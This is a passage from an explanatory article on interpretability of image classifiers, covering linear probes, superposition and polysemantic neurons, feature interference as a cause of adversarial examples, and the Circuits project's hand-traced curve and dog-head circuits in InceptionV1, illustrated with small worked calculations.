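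The network may still not use it, because later layers can ignore a direction just as they can ignore a single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the activations.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how fitting can steer a probe towards directions the network does not use. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each one is

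w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a strong signal has a covariance of 0.5 with "dog" and a variance of 1, while a faint one has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the faint signal gets 20 times the weight. If λ/n is 0.01, they become about 0.5 and 0.1.

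Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, with probes for people's year of birth. They replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a suitable penalty fitted less well, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. The mathematics applies to any linear probe with a numerical target, but the experiment does not show how often dog probes in image classifiers have this problem.

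Removing even a well-chosen direction may not cleanly test whether a model uses the information encoded there. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a model, BAGEL, in which probes could read spatial information. Removing the directions they found did not selectively impair BAGEL's use of that information, which was entangled with the model's general abilities.

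A dog direction could easily have the same problem. In AlexNet, the cosine between the "dog" and "cat" directions is 0.81. If a cat picture's activations lay exactly along the cat direction, removing the dog direction would reduce the cat reading to 1 − 0.81², or about a third, of its original value. The network would then do worse on cats as well, so the experiment could not show that the direction was specific to dogs.

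## Why a network stores several features in the same neurons

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and cars, and other neurons also respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

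The best-developed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most pictures, so two overlapping features seldom appear together.

### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. Their model starts with a list of feature values f, such as 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car", and squeezes it into a smaller number of neurons:

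h = Wf

Here h is the list of activations, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. The model then tries to recover the original list:

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

To read a feature, it takes the weighted sum of the neurons along that feature's own direction, adds a bias b and applies ReLU.

Suppose two neurons have to store three features. "Dog" gets the direction (1, 0), "car" gets (−1/2, √3/2) and "cat" gets (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. With a bias of zero, the readings are as follows.

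| In the picture | Activations | Readings for dog, car, cat | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dog, car and cat | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a picture contains only a dog, "car" and "cat" each get a reading of −0.5. This false signal is called interference. Because it is negative here, ReLU removes it and leaves only the dog. When a dog and a car appear together, each reads at half strength. When all three appear, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an empty picture.

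*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store red, green and blue, and shows that a dark red and a medium salmon produce identical activations. Similarly, a dog with a value of 1/3 produces the same activations as a dog with a value of 1 together with a car and a cat at 2/3 each.

Storing several features in the same neurons therefore works only if the features seldom appear together. If three features each appear independently in one picture in 100, only about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57 per cent.

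ReLU alone cannot remove positive interference. When five features share two neurons, their directions form a pentagon, and if only the dog feature is active, its two neighbouring features each have a reading of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that their models learned a slightly negative bias, which pushes these readings to zero, and slightly longer feature vectors to compensate for the lost signal.

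### When sharing pays

Sharing neurons lets a network store more features but causes errors when those features occur together. In the simplest case, one neuron stores two features, with "dog" as +1 and "car" as −1, so that ReLU(h) recovers the dog and ReLU(−h) recovers the car. This fails only when both are present, because their values cancel. If the neuron stored only one of the two, the network would never have any information about the other.

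Let p be the probability that each feature is present, and let I be the importance of the car, meaning how heavily an error about it counts compared with an error about the dog. With features that are either on or off, the average squared errors are

- sharing the neuron: p²(1 + I)
- storing only the dog: I · p(1 − p)
- storing only the car: p(1 − p)

If the dog and the car matter equally, sharing the neuron is better whenever p is below 1/3. If one matters ten times as much as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 1/12, and above that it is better to store only the more important one.

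Elhage and colleagues mapped these three outcomes in what they call a phase diagram, by analogy with ice, water and steam. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs containing each feature from 100 to 1 per cent, and trained ten models at each point. Their thresholds differ from the ones above because their features had values spread between 0 and 1, but the boundaries were similarly sharp. The training results largely matched the calculated map. The best arrangement changes abruptly where the error curves of two arrangements cross, because a different arrangement then has the lowest error.

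Sharing neurons among features never helps a network without ReLU. In a model with 20 features and five neurons, the version without ReLU always stored the five most important features and left out the rest. The version with ReLU did the same when the features were always present, but as they became rarer, it stored more of them, beginning with the less important ones.

These models apply ReLU only when reading the features, whereas InceptionV1 applies it to the neurons themselves. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with ReLU on the neurons. When features were common, each neuron tended to store just one. As features became rarer, more neurons stored several, and some models contained both dedicated and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does.

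### Which features share

When features tended to occur together, the toy models placed them at right angles if there was room, so that they didn't interfere with one another. Features that rarely occurred together overlapped instead, where possible in a way that gave negative readings. Elhage and colleagues give the examples of fur, ears and eyes, which occur together on animals, and corners, windows and doors, which occur together on buildings. The car feature that InceptionV1 stores in dog neurons fits this pattern, since few training pictures show both a car and a dog.

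*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls overlap between features incidental if it merely saves space, and structural if it reflects a real relationship between them. The strong overlap between AlexNet's "dog" and "cat" directions is probably structural, because dogs and cats both have fur, paws and muzzles. Separating the directions completely would discard the information that the animals are alike.

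The toy models also formed strikingly regular shapes. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the features often arranged themselves in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. One can calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. For a feature in the triangle it is

1 / (1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 2/3

where the 0.5s are its overlaps with the other two. Three features at 2/3 each exactly fill the two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neatness is partly a quirk of their model. Its features were all equally common, equally important and independent, which is not true of ears, wheels and grass.

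### How many features fit

A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. If d features have directions of length 1, then at least one pair must have an overlap of at least

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) )

For three features in two neurons, this gives 0.5, the overlap in the triangle. For 5,000 features in the 512 neurons of mixed4b it gives 0.042, and for a million features it gives 0.044. These are minimum values, and the real overlaps may be much larger.

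Small overlaps can still add up. If 20 other features are active and each adds 0.042 to the reading for "dog", the total is 0.84, almost as much as a real dog would give. If the signs of these contributions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.19 in size.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many neurons a layer needs if a fixed weighted sum must read every feature accurately, whichever k of the d features are active. The answer is roughly

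m ≈ k² · log d

up to a constant that depends on the permitted error. They proved that this many neurons are enough, and that the true minimum is at most slightly lower. The k² arises because k errors may all point the same way, so each overlap must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Making the overlaps k times smaller takes about k² times as many neurons.

Under this formula, squaring the number of features only doubles the neurons needed, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples them. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not reduce the number of neurons much. Searching for the smallest set of active features that could have produced the activations requires only about k · log(d/k) neurons, but the next layer of a network starts with weighted sums, so it cannot carry out this search in one step.

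The k² result covers the worst combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared worst and typical cases in a model where features are either on or off and the only task is to tell which are on. If every combination must work, the number of active features can be at most about the square root of the number of neurons. If only almost all random combinations must work, the limit is nearly proportional to the number of neurons.

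Garg and colleagues also point out that the direction in which a layer stores a feature can differ from the direction used to read it. Suppose the layer stores "dog" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. Reading "dog" with the weights (1, −4/3) gives 1 for a dog and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for a cat. Interference depends on the overlap between the direction used to read one feature and the directions used to store the others, so two stored directions can overlap strongly without causing interference. The cosine of 0.81 between AlexNet's "dog" and "cat" probes compares two reading directions, so it does not measure interference.

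A classifier also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, such as a dog's head from a snout and two ears. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute with packed features. Theirs learned to calculate the absolute values of more numbers than it had neurons, provided that most of the numbers were usually zero. But computing requires a larger network than storing does, as Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 for certain families of yes-or-no tasks with few active inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in such a family needs wider layers than one that only stores the answers. The capacity formulas for storage therefore overestimate how many features a layer can handle when it also has to compute.

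### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A neuron can also become polysemantic when the network has more than enough neurons for its features. Its random starting weights may make it respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses. If the neuron that responded most to each of 100 features were picked at random from 1,000, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be left over. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed with theory and experiments that this chance sharing can survive training, for example when a penalty or random noise acts on the neurons. They call it incidental polysemanticity. It is most likely to last when the two features never occur together, because sharing then causes no errors that training could correct.

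*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides more evidence that the values a network starts training with affect how many mixed neurons it ends up with. Small models that started with negative biases ended up with about as many clean neurons as the best models trained with a penalty on activations, and had a lower loss. In those models at least, good performance did not require mixed neurons.

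A neuron can also respond to several features because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "car" is (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both, but the directions are at right angles, so reading "dog" on a picture of a car gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The features don't interfere and there are enough neurons for both, but neither feature lines up with a single neuron. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by how much the directions overlap and how well a readout recovers the features, rather than by whether single neurons respond to several features.

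*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes ResNet-50's mixed neurons to this kind of mismatch, although it accepts that steps such as ReLU encourage features to line up with neurons. But ReLU makes pure rotation an unlikely explanation for ResNet-50. The car in the example requires an activation of −0.6, which a neuron cannot have after ReLU. Two directions without negative numbers can be at right angles only if they share no neurons. Rotation could still occur if neurons had some resting activity that a feature could lower. It is more plausible where ReLU is not applied, such as in the main activations that a vision transformer passes from one layer to the next.

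The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Superposition | Chance at the start | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons? | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Do the directions overlap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of adding neurons | Fewer mixed neurons | Fewer accidents, but some remain | Little change |
| Retraining from new random weights | Many of the same features overlap | Different features share | Different mixtures |

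The prediction about retraining is least certain for superposition, because it holds only if the data favour some arrangements over others. A network could also have mixed neurons of all three kinds.

### What researchers have measured in vision networks

Most of these predictions are hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real classifier. The final layer is an exception, since its weights define one direction for each label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that ResNet-18 reads 1,000 labels from 512 neurons, so those directions cannot all be at right angles. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons feeding its final layer, which is enough for all of them to be at right angles. Its directions for similar breeds probably overlap anyway, because the same ears and coats count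 as evidence for several breeds.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers from five different random starts and compared how the directions for the labels overlapped. On CIFAR-10, with ten neurons for ten labels, the patterns of overlap had a correlation of 0.80 between runs. With only two neurons, the correlation was 0.99. "Cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The random starts cannot explain such consistent patterns. However, these patterns involve labels in the last layer, so they do not show why a neuron halfway through a network responds to both cats and cars.

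Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether activations add up as h = Wf implies. They gave a vision transformer a photograph of a dog, one of a cat and one of both animals. The sum of the activations for the two separate photographs was close to the activations for the joint photograph. Ten further examples supported the result, and adding raw pixels did not produce the same effect. This is good evidence that the network represents the two animals additively, but it does not show that there are more features than neurons, because activations could add up equally well in a layer with more neurons than features.

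Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate the number of features per neuron. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry on the list accounts for some share p of the total activity, and they define the effective number of features as

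F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If four entries have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a layer of two neurons with an F of 4 has two features per neuron.

In toy models with known features, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In real networks, its accuracy depends on whether the autoencoder's list of features matches the network's own. If the autoencoder splits one dog feature into several breed-like entries, the estimate will be too high.

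### Overlap and adversarial examples

Interference may also help explain adversarial examples. On ordinary pictures, few features are active at once and the false signals stay small, but an attacker can change a picture so that many small false signals add up. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, changing each feature by 0.1 in whichever direction helps the attacker shifts the reading for "dog" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

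Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition increased. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about real networks, since there are other good explanations of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In models with 100 features and 20 neurons, they increased superposition by making features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it. But vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Training the models on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition.

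In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of the argument, because nobody knows how to directly change the amount of superposition in a trained classifier. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet under attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In an ordinary ResNet-18, a strong attack also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

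Both results fit the theory, but neither is conclusive. Ilyas and colleagues showed that training on attacked pictures makes fragile patterns useless. The robust networks may therefore be easier to reconstruct because they respond to fewer patterns, whether or not overlap made the ordinary network vulnerable.

Bereska and colleagues found the opposite relationship in some of their networks, where training on attacked pictures improved robustness but increased the number of features per neuron. The number rose when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and fell when the task was hard or the network was small. ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so the two studies may be compatible, but superposition cannot be the only thing that determines robustness.

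Stevinson and colleagues made the most specific prediction. If overlap causes the vulnerability, the feature directions should determine what a successful attack looks like. In small artificial networks, they calculated the best attack from the weights and compared it with the attacks that an ordinary search found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97. When there were as many neurons as classes, the directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, and 5 per cent of the time when the features were independent.

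They then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted before the output. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as they had predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes not part of the attack.

| Neurons per class in the narrow layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
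|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The correlation between predicted and actual effects was strongest in a network with two neurons for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 58.7 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for a network with ten neurons. In the ten-neuron network, the predicted effects account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the actual effects.

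A wide layer can still behave like a narrow one. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and strengthened weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the activations varied along fewer directions. The correlation was 0.14 with about 29 directions and 0.79 with six.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack, but that vulnerability can have other causes. Their main tests use the final layer, where the labels identify the directions. To test whether an attack on a dog picture exploits overlap between ears, fur and wheels in the middle of the network, researchers would first have to find the directions for those features.

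## The dog-head detector traced by hand through the weights

In 2020 and 2021, a group based mainly at OpenAI tried to understand InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, along with the weights between the neurons. This work, the Circuits project, is the strongest case so far that people can make sense of a classifier's weights. Its opening essay, *Zoom In*, makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them.
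2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features. The researchers call their claims speculative and compare them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was wrong.

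### Curves made of smaller curves

The group's most detailed evidence is about curves. The module mixed3b has ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. When the group rotated a picture that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle became active.

These neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve neuron to each later one. If both neurons detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. Here is a simplified example, with invented numbers, for two neurons that detect arches. Each # marks a place where the early neuron has an activation of 1.

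```
weights                   early neuron
 0   0   0   0   0        .  .  .  .  .
 0   1   2   1   0        .  #  #  #  .
 2   0  -1   0   2        #  .  .  .  #
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1        .  .  .  .  .
 0   0   0   0   0        .  .  .  .  .
```

The weighted sum is 8. If the curve in the picture were one row lower, the sum would be −3. The later neuron therefore responds strongly only when small pieces of arch lie along a larger arch. The weights from early neurons that detect the opposite orientation, a bowl, are negative along the same path, so a bowl there lowers the sum.

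*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that these patterns rotate with the neurons. If one later neuron detects curves rotated a quarter turn from those another detects, its grid of weights is rotated a quarter turn too, and its main input comes from an early neuron rotated by the same amount. This leaves fewer patterns to interpret. Ten early neurons feeding ten later ones would have 100 grids between them, but if each grid depended only on the angle between its two neurons, there would be only ten patterns, each with ten rotated copies.

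The symmetry is approximate. The group chose the four curve neurons in its diagrams because they had clean weights and even spacing, and it warns that one member of a family may have slightly different connections from the rest. It also tested the idea by training a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network was very inaccurate, but as the group had predicted, it developed curve and fur-direction detectors that resembled those in InceptionV1.

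### The hand-written copy

It is easy to misinterpret patterns in a grid of weights. To check its understanding, the group wrote its own weights for curve detection instead of copying the trained ones. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these neurons with the trained ones on artificial drawings of curves and found that the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and angles.

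The trained circuit has about 50,000 weights, so this is good evidence that the group had understood its main algorithm. But drawings of curves are much simpler than photographs, in which colour and texture also vary. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, reports that inserting the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 mostly restored its original performance. The same list still includes, as open problems, how much performance such a copy can recover and whether it can handle colour, so the copy may have restored less than that.

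The group also found that later neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect, to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. The group could not rule out that a curve neuron occasionally responds to something else. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous curve structure in the network's activations.

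### Two pathways for dogs' heads

The dog-head circuit is deeper in the network and harder to check with drawings. It spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and includes neuron 4b:409. Olah and colleagues say it assembles a head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

Some of these features already have a direction. Neurons in mixed3b detect fur that parts in a particular way, and mirrored neurons detect snouts. In the middle layers generally, rotated copies of a feature become less common and mirror images more common. This makes sense for animals, since a dog in a photograph may face left or right but is rarely upside down.

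Over three layers, the network keeps left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways. In the left pathway, features of left-facing heads have positive weights and features of right-facing heads have negative ones. The signs are reversed in the right pathway. Each pathway therefore inhibits the other at every step, which sharpens the difference between them.

The weights also depend on where the parts are. One pair of neurons in mixed4b detects heads with necks. When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck, so the left-facing neuron has positive weights from the left-facing head detector only on the left side of its grid. A left-facing head to the right of the neck does not excite it. Neighbouring positions in these layers are 16 pixels apart, so a 5×5 filter can relate parts whose centres are 64 pixels apart. That is about twice the width of the patches in BagNet, which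 could not use the arrangement of distant parts.

Finally, some neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Their weights from the left-facing and right-facing detectors are mirror images, with the positive weights extending from the centre of the grid in a different direction for each pathway. A left-facing head is centred to the right of its snout, and a right-facing head to the left, so this arrangement places the snout at the same point in both cases.

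Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", because the network first detects two cases separately and then responds to either. Later neurons also use where a dog is relative to other things. In a mirrored pair of neurons that detect a person beside an animal, human detectors excite each neuron from one side of the grid and inhibit it from the other, while dog detectors do the reverse.

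### Why the circuit is more than a jumble of parts

A simpler network could recognise heads facing either way without two pathways, by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared near one another. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate.

A small model shows the difference. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at one place in the picture, and r the evidence for a right-facing one. With two pathways that inhibit each other, the calculation is

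left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

head = left + right

The simpler network would just calculate l + r.

| In the picture | l | r | Simple sum | Two pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right-facing head | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parts of both, jumbled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Unlike the simple sum, the two pathways can distinguish the jumble from a real head, because the evidence for one direction cancels the evidence for the other. Logicians call this kind of rule exclusive or (XOR), meaning one or the other but not both. Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some XOR-like properties. The inhibition in InceptionV1 may be less exact than in the model.

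They also found more direct connections, through which parts of heads influence the later head detectors without passing through either pathway. A jumble of eyes and fur might therefore still activate those detectors to some extent. This helps explain how InceptionV1 can have neurons that depend on the arrangement of a head, yet usually chose the texture in tests on altered pictures where texture and outline pointed to different answers.

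### The car in the dog neurons

The car detector in mixed4c is as easy to interpret as the neurons for heads with necks. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) made a synthetic picture for each position in the detector's grid of weights, showing what the weights there respond to together. The pictures show windows above wheels.

This clean car neuron comes just before mixed4d, the layer whose dog neurons also respond to cars. If mixed neurons appeared only because the network could not easily separate evidence for cars from evidence for dogs, there should have been no clean car neuron before them. Olah and colleagues conclude that the mixing is, in some sense, deliberate.

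A later layer can still recover the car. Suppose three neurons in mixed4d each detect a different kind of dog. A dog gives one of them an activation of 2 and leaves the others at 0, while a car gives all three an activation of 1. A later neuron could detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 2. The result is 3 − 2 = 1 for a car and 2 − 2 = 0 for a dog. If a dog and a car appear together, the activations are 3, 1 and 1, and the result is 3 instead of 1. Few training pictures would cause this error.

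The case is strong evidence that mixing can happen after a network has separated two features, but the random starting weights could still be the reason the car feature ended up in dog neurons. Retraining the network from several random starts would help settle this.

Mixed neurons also make the weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The curve and dog-head circuits were readable partly because each of their neurons seemed to have one main meaning.

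### Small weights and skipped steps

The group traced the largest weights and left most of the small ones unexplained. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter, but that mixed neurons suggest these weights could be important.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to judge how much the small weights matter. A neuron like 4b:409 has 12,800 weights when they are multiplied out to the layer before. Suppose the 100 largest are all 1, the other 12,700 are all 0.02 in size, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 100. If the small weights all have the same sign, they contribute 254. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 2. Which case is closer to the truth depends on which inputs are active together, and the sizes of the individual weights don't show that.

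Another problem is that multiplying out the weights ignores the ReLU at the intermediate neurons. The group usually skipped these neurons because each tends to have several meanings. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights and also use them to connect neurons further apart.

Expanded weights can hide a real connection between neurons. For example, some neurons detect a change from fine detail to a smooth area, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. One responds when the fine detail is on the left, and another when it is on the right. A boundary detector in the next layer adds the two together, so it responds to either change. But the first neuron has positive weights for detail on the left and negative weights for detail on the right, and the second has the reverse. The expanded weights therefore cancel, and the boundary detector appears not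 to depend on fine detail at all.

The dog-head circuit has the same structure. In the small model above, ignoring ReLU gives (l − r) + (r − l) = 0, but with ReLU the result is 2 whichever way the head faces. Someone who used expanded weights across both steps could conclude that evidence for a dog's head has no effect on the dog-head detector. The group avoided this by tracing the circuit layer by layer, but it still ignored the ReLU within each module.

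The evidence for the third claim, that similar features and circuits form in other networks, was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several other networks, but had not compared circuits systematically. Olah told a conference in 2020 that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand completely.

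### The promised test

A claim about a circuit is easier to test than a claim about a whole network. As *Zoom In* points out, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The essay said a later article would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test it this way.

That article did not appear in the project's series. None of the nine articles Distill lists there is about dogs' heads, and the journal went on hiatus on 2 July 2021 (Distill, 2021).

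Olah's conference slides report that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This fits the group's account of the circuit and suggests that the more direct connections cannot fully replace the right-facing pathway. But the slide gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many animals the network got wrong and whether it still recognised those facing left. The slide also refers to animals, not just dogs, so the neuron may have a broader role than its name suggests.

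Removing a neuron shows that it matters, but not that the two pathways inhibit each other as described. A more precise test would set only the negative weights between the pathways to zero. In the small model, this would raise the response to jumbled parts from 0 to 2 and leave the response to a normal head at 2. The same result in InceptionV1 would be much stronger evidence that the group had understood the circuit.

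### The names came from pictures

The group could trace these circuits only because it had already used photographs and synthetic pictures to name the neurons. Without those names, the dog-head circuit is just a set of positive and negative weights between numbered neurons.

Curve detectors come closest to being readable from the weights alone, without running the network. They are only a few layers above the pixels, so in principle a patient reader could work up from the first layer's weights. But the group used pictures for the curve detectors too, and dogs' heads involve many more layers and combinations.

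The network's weights determine what appears in a synthetic picture, so the pictures and the weights are not independent evidence. If the weights make a neuron respond to a snout on the left, the picture will probably have one there, so agreement between the two is partly guaranteed. The weights also show inhibition, which is easy to miss in pictures that excite a neuron. A picture made for the left-facing detector shows a left-facing head, but it doesn't show that signs of a right-facing head would suppress the response.

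A wrong or incomplete name for a neuron affects how we interpret every weight connected to it. Someone who looked only at the photographs that most excite the mixed neurons in mixed4d might name them all dog detectors. They would then find positive weights from the car neuron and conclude that the network treats cars as evidence of dogs.

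## Why weights alone do not reveal what they encode

A trained classifier's weights and program together determine its answer to every possible picture, so the weights contain everything the network learned about dogs. But researchers could read the curve and dog-head circuits only after they had used pictures to name the neurons. Several properties of trained networks make the weights hard to interpret without those names.

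### Order and scale are arbitrary

A neuron's position in its layer has no meaning. If someone swaps two neurons and moves all their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network produces the same outputs as before. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders (512 × 511 × … × 1), which is more than 10^1166. Fewer orders work in InceptionV1, because a neuron with a 5×5 filter can't change places with one that has a 3×3 filter. But the four groups of neurons in its mixed4b layer, with 160, 224, 64 and 64 members, can still be ordered in more than 10^893 ways.

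The random starting weights determine which of these orders training produces. Neuron 409 of mixed4b seems to detect dogs' heads in the copy that Olah's group studied, but there is no reason to expect neuron 409 to do so in a newly trained copy. The same problem affects programs that take weights as input. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well language models work with weights, cites earlier methods designed to allow for reordered neurons.

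In a plain ReLU network, the size of a weight is arbitrary too, because

max(0, 10z) = 10 · max(0, z)

Multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten makes its activations ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. Suppose a dog-head neuron has an incoming weight of 0.3 from a snout detector and an outgoing weight of 2 to "beagle". Weights of 3 and 0.2 would produce the same result. Someone who ranked neurons by their incoming weights could therefore put this one near the top or the bottom, depending on which pair the network had.

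Training usually narrows this choice through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large overall, so training tends towards that scale. Weight decay does not favour any particular order of the neurons.

Only the network's inputs and outputs have a fixed order. The first layer's weights apply to pixels at known positions, and the last layer's weights produce scores for numbered labels. Even so, a label's name, such as "golden retriever", comes from a separate list and isn't stored in the weights.

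### One weight for many connections

At any one position in the filter, the 25 connections that Olah and colleagues counted between two neurons with five meanings each have to share a single weight. A smaller invented case shows what this does. Suppose the earlier neuron responds to cats and cars, and the later one stands for both "furry animal" and "road". The network would ideally have four separate weights:

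| | Furry animal | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1 | −1 |
| Car | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a neuron that responds to both cats and cars feeds into one that responds to both furry animals and roads. A single weight connects them. A weight of +1 correctly links cats to furry animals and cars to roads, but it also makes a cat count as evidence for a road and a car as evidence for a furry animal. A weight of −1 corrects those two errors but gets the two correct links wrong. Other neurons, with different mixtures of meanings, have to correct the errors. So even a reader who knows everything both neurons respond to can't tell which link a weight of +1 serves without also examining the neurons that correct it.

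### Paths that open and close

An early neuron usually affects a label through many intermediate neurons. A signal from one neuron in mixed3b to one in mixed4c can pass through any of 512 neurons in mixed4a and then any of 512 in mixed4b, which makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 paths. There are about 5 × 10^19 paths from a neuron in mixed3b to a label. These counts leave out the different positions in the picture and the narrow layers inside each module.

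A path carries a signal only if every neuron along it is active. In this invented example, fur affects the score for "dog" through two neurons, P and Q:

P = max(0, fur + snout − 1)

Q = max(0, fur + wheel − 1)

dog = 2P − Q

Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives fur a total weight of 2 − 1 = 1. But the effect of adding fur depends on what else is in the picture.

| Already in the picture | Change in "dog" when fur is added |
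|---|---|
| Neither snout nor wheel | 0 |
| Snout | +2 |
| Wheel | −1 |
| Snout and wheel | +1 |

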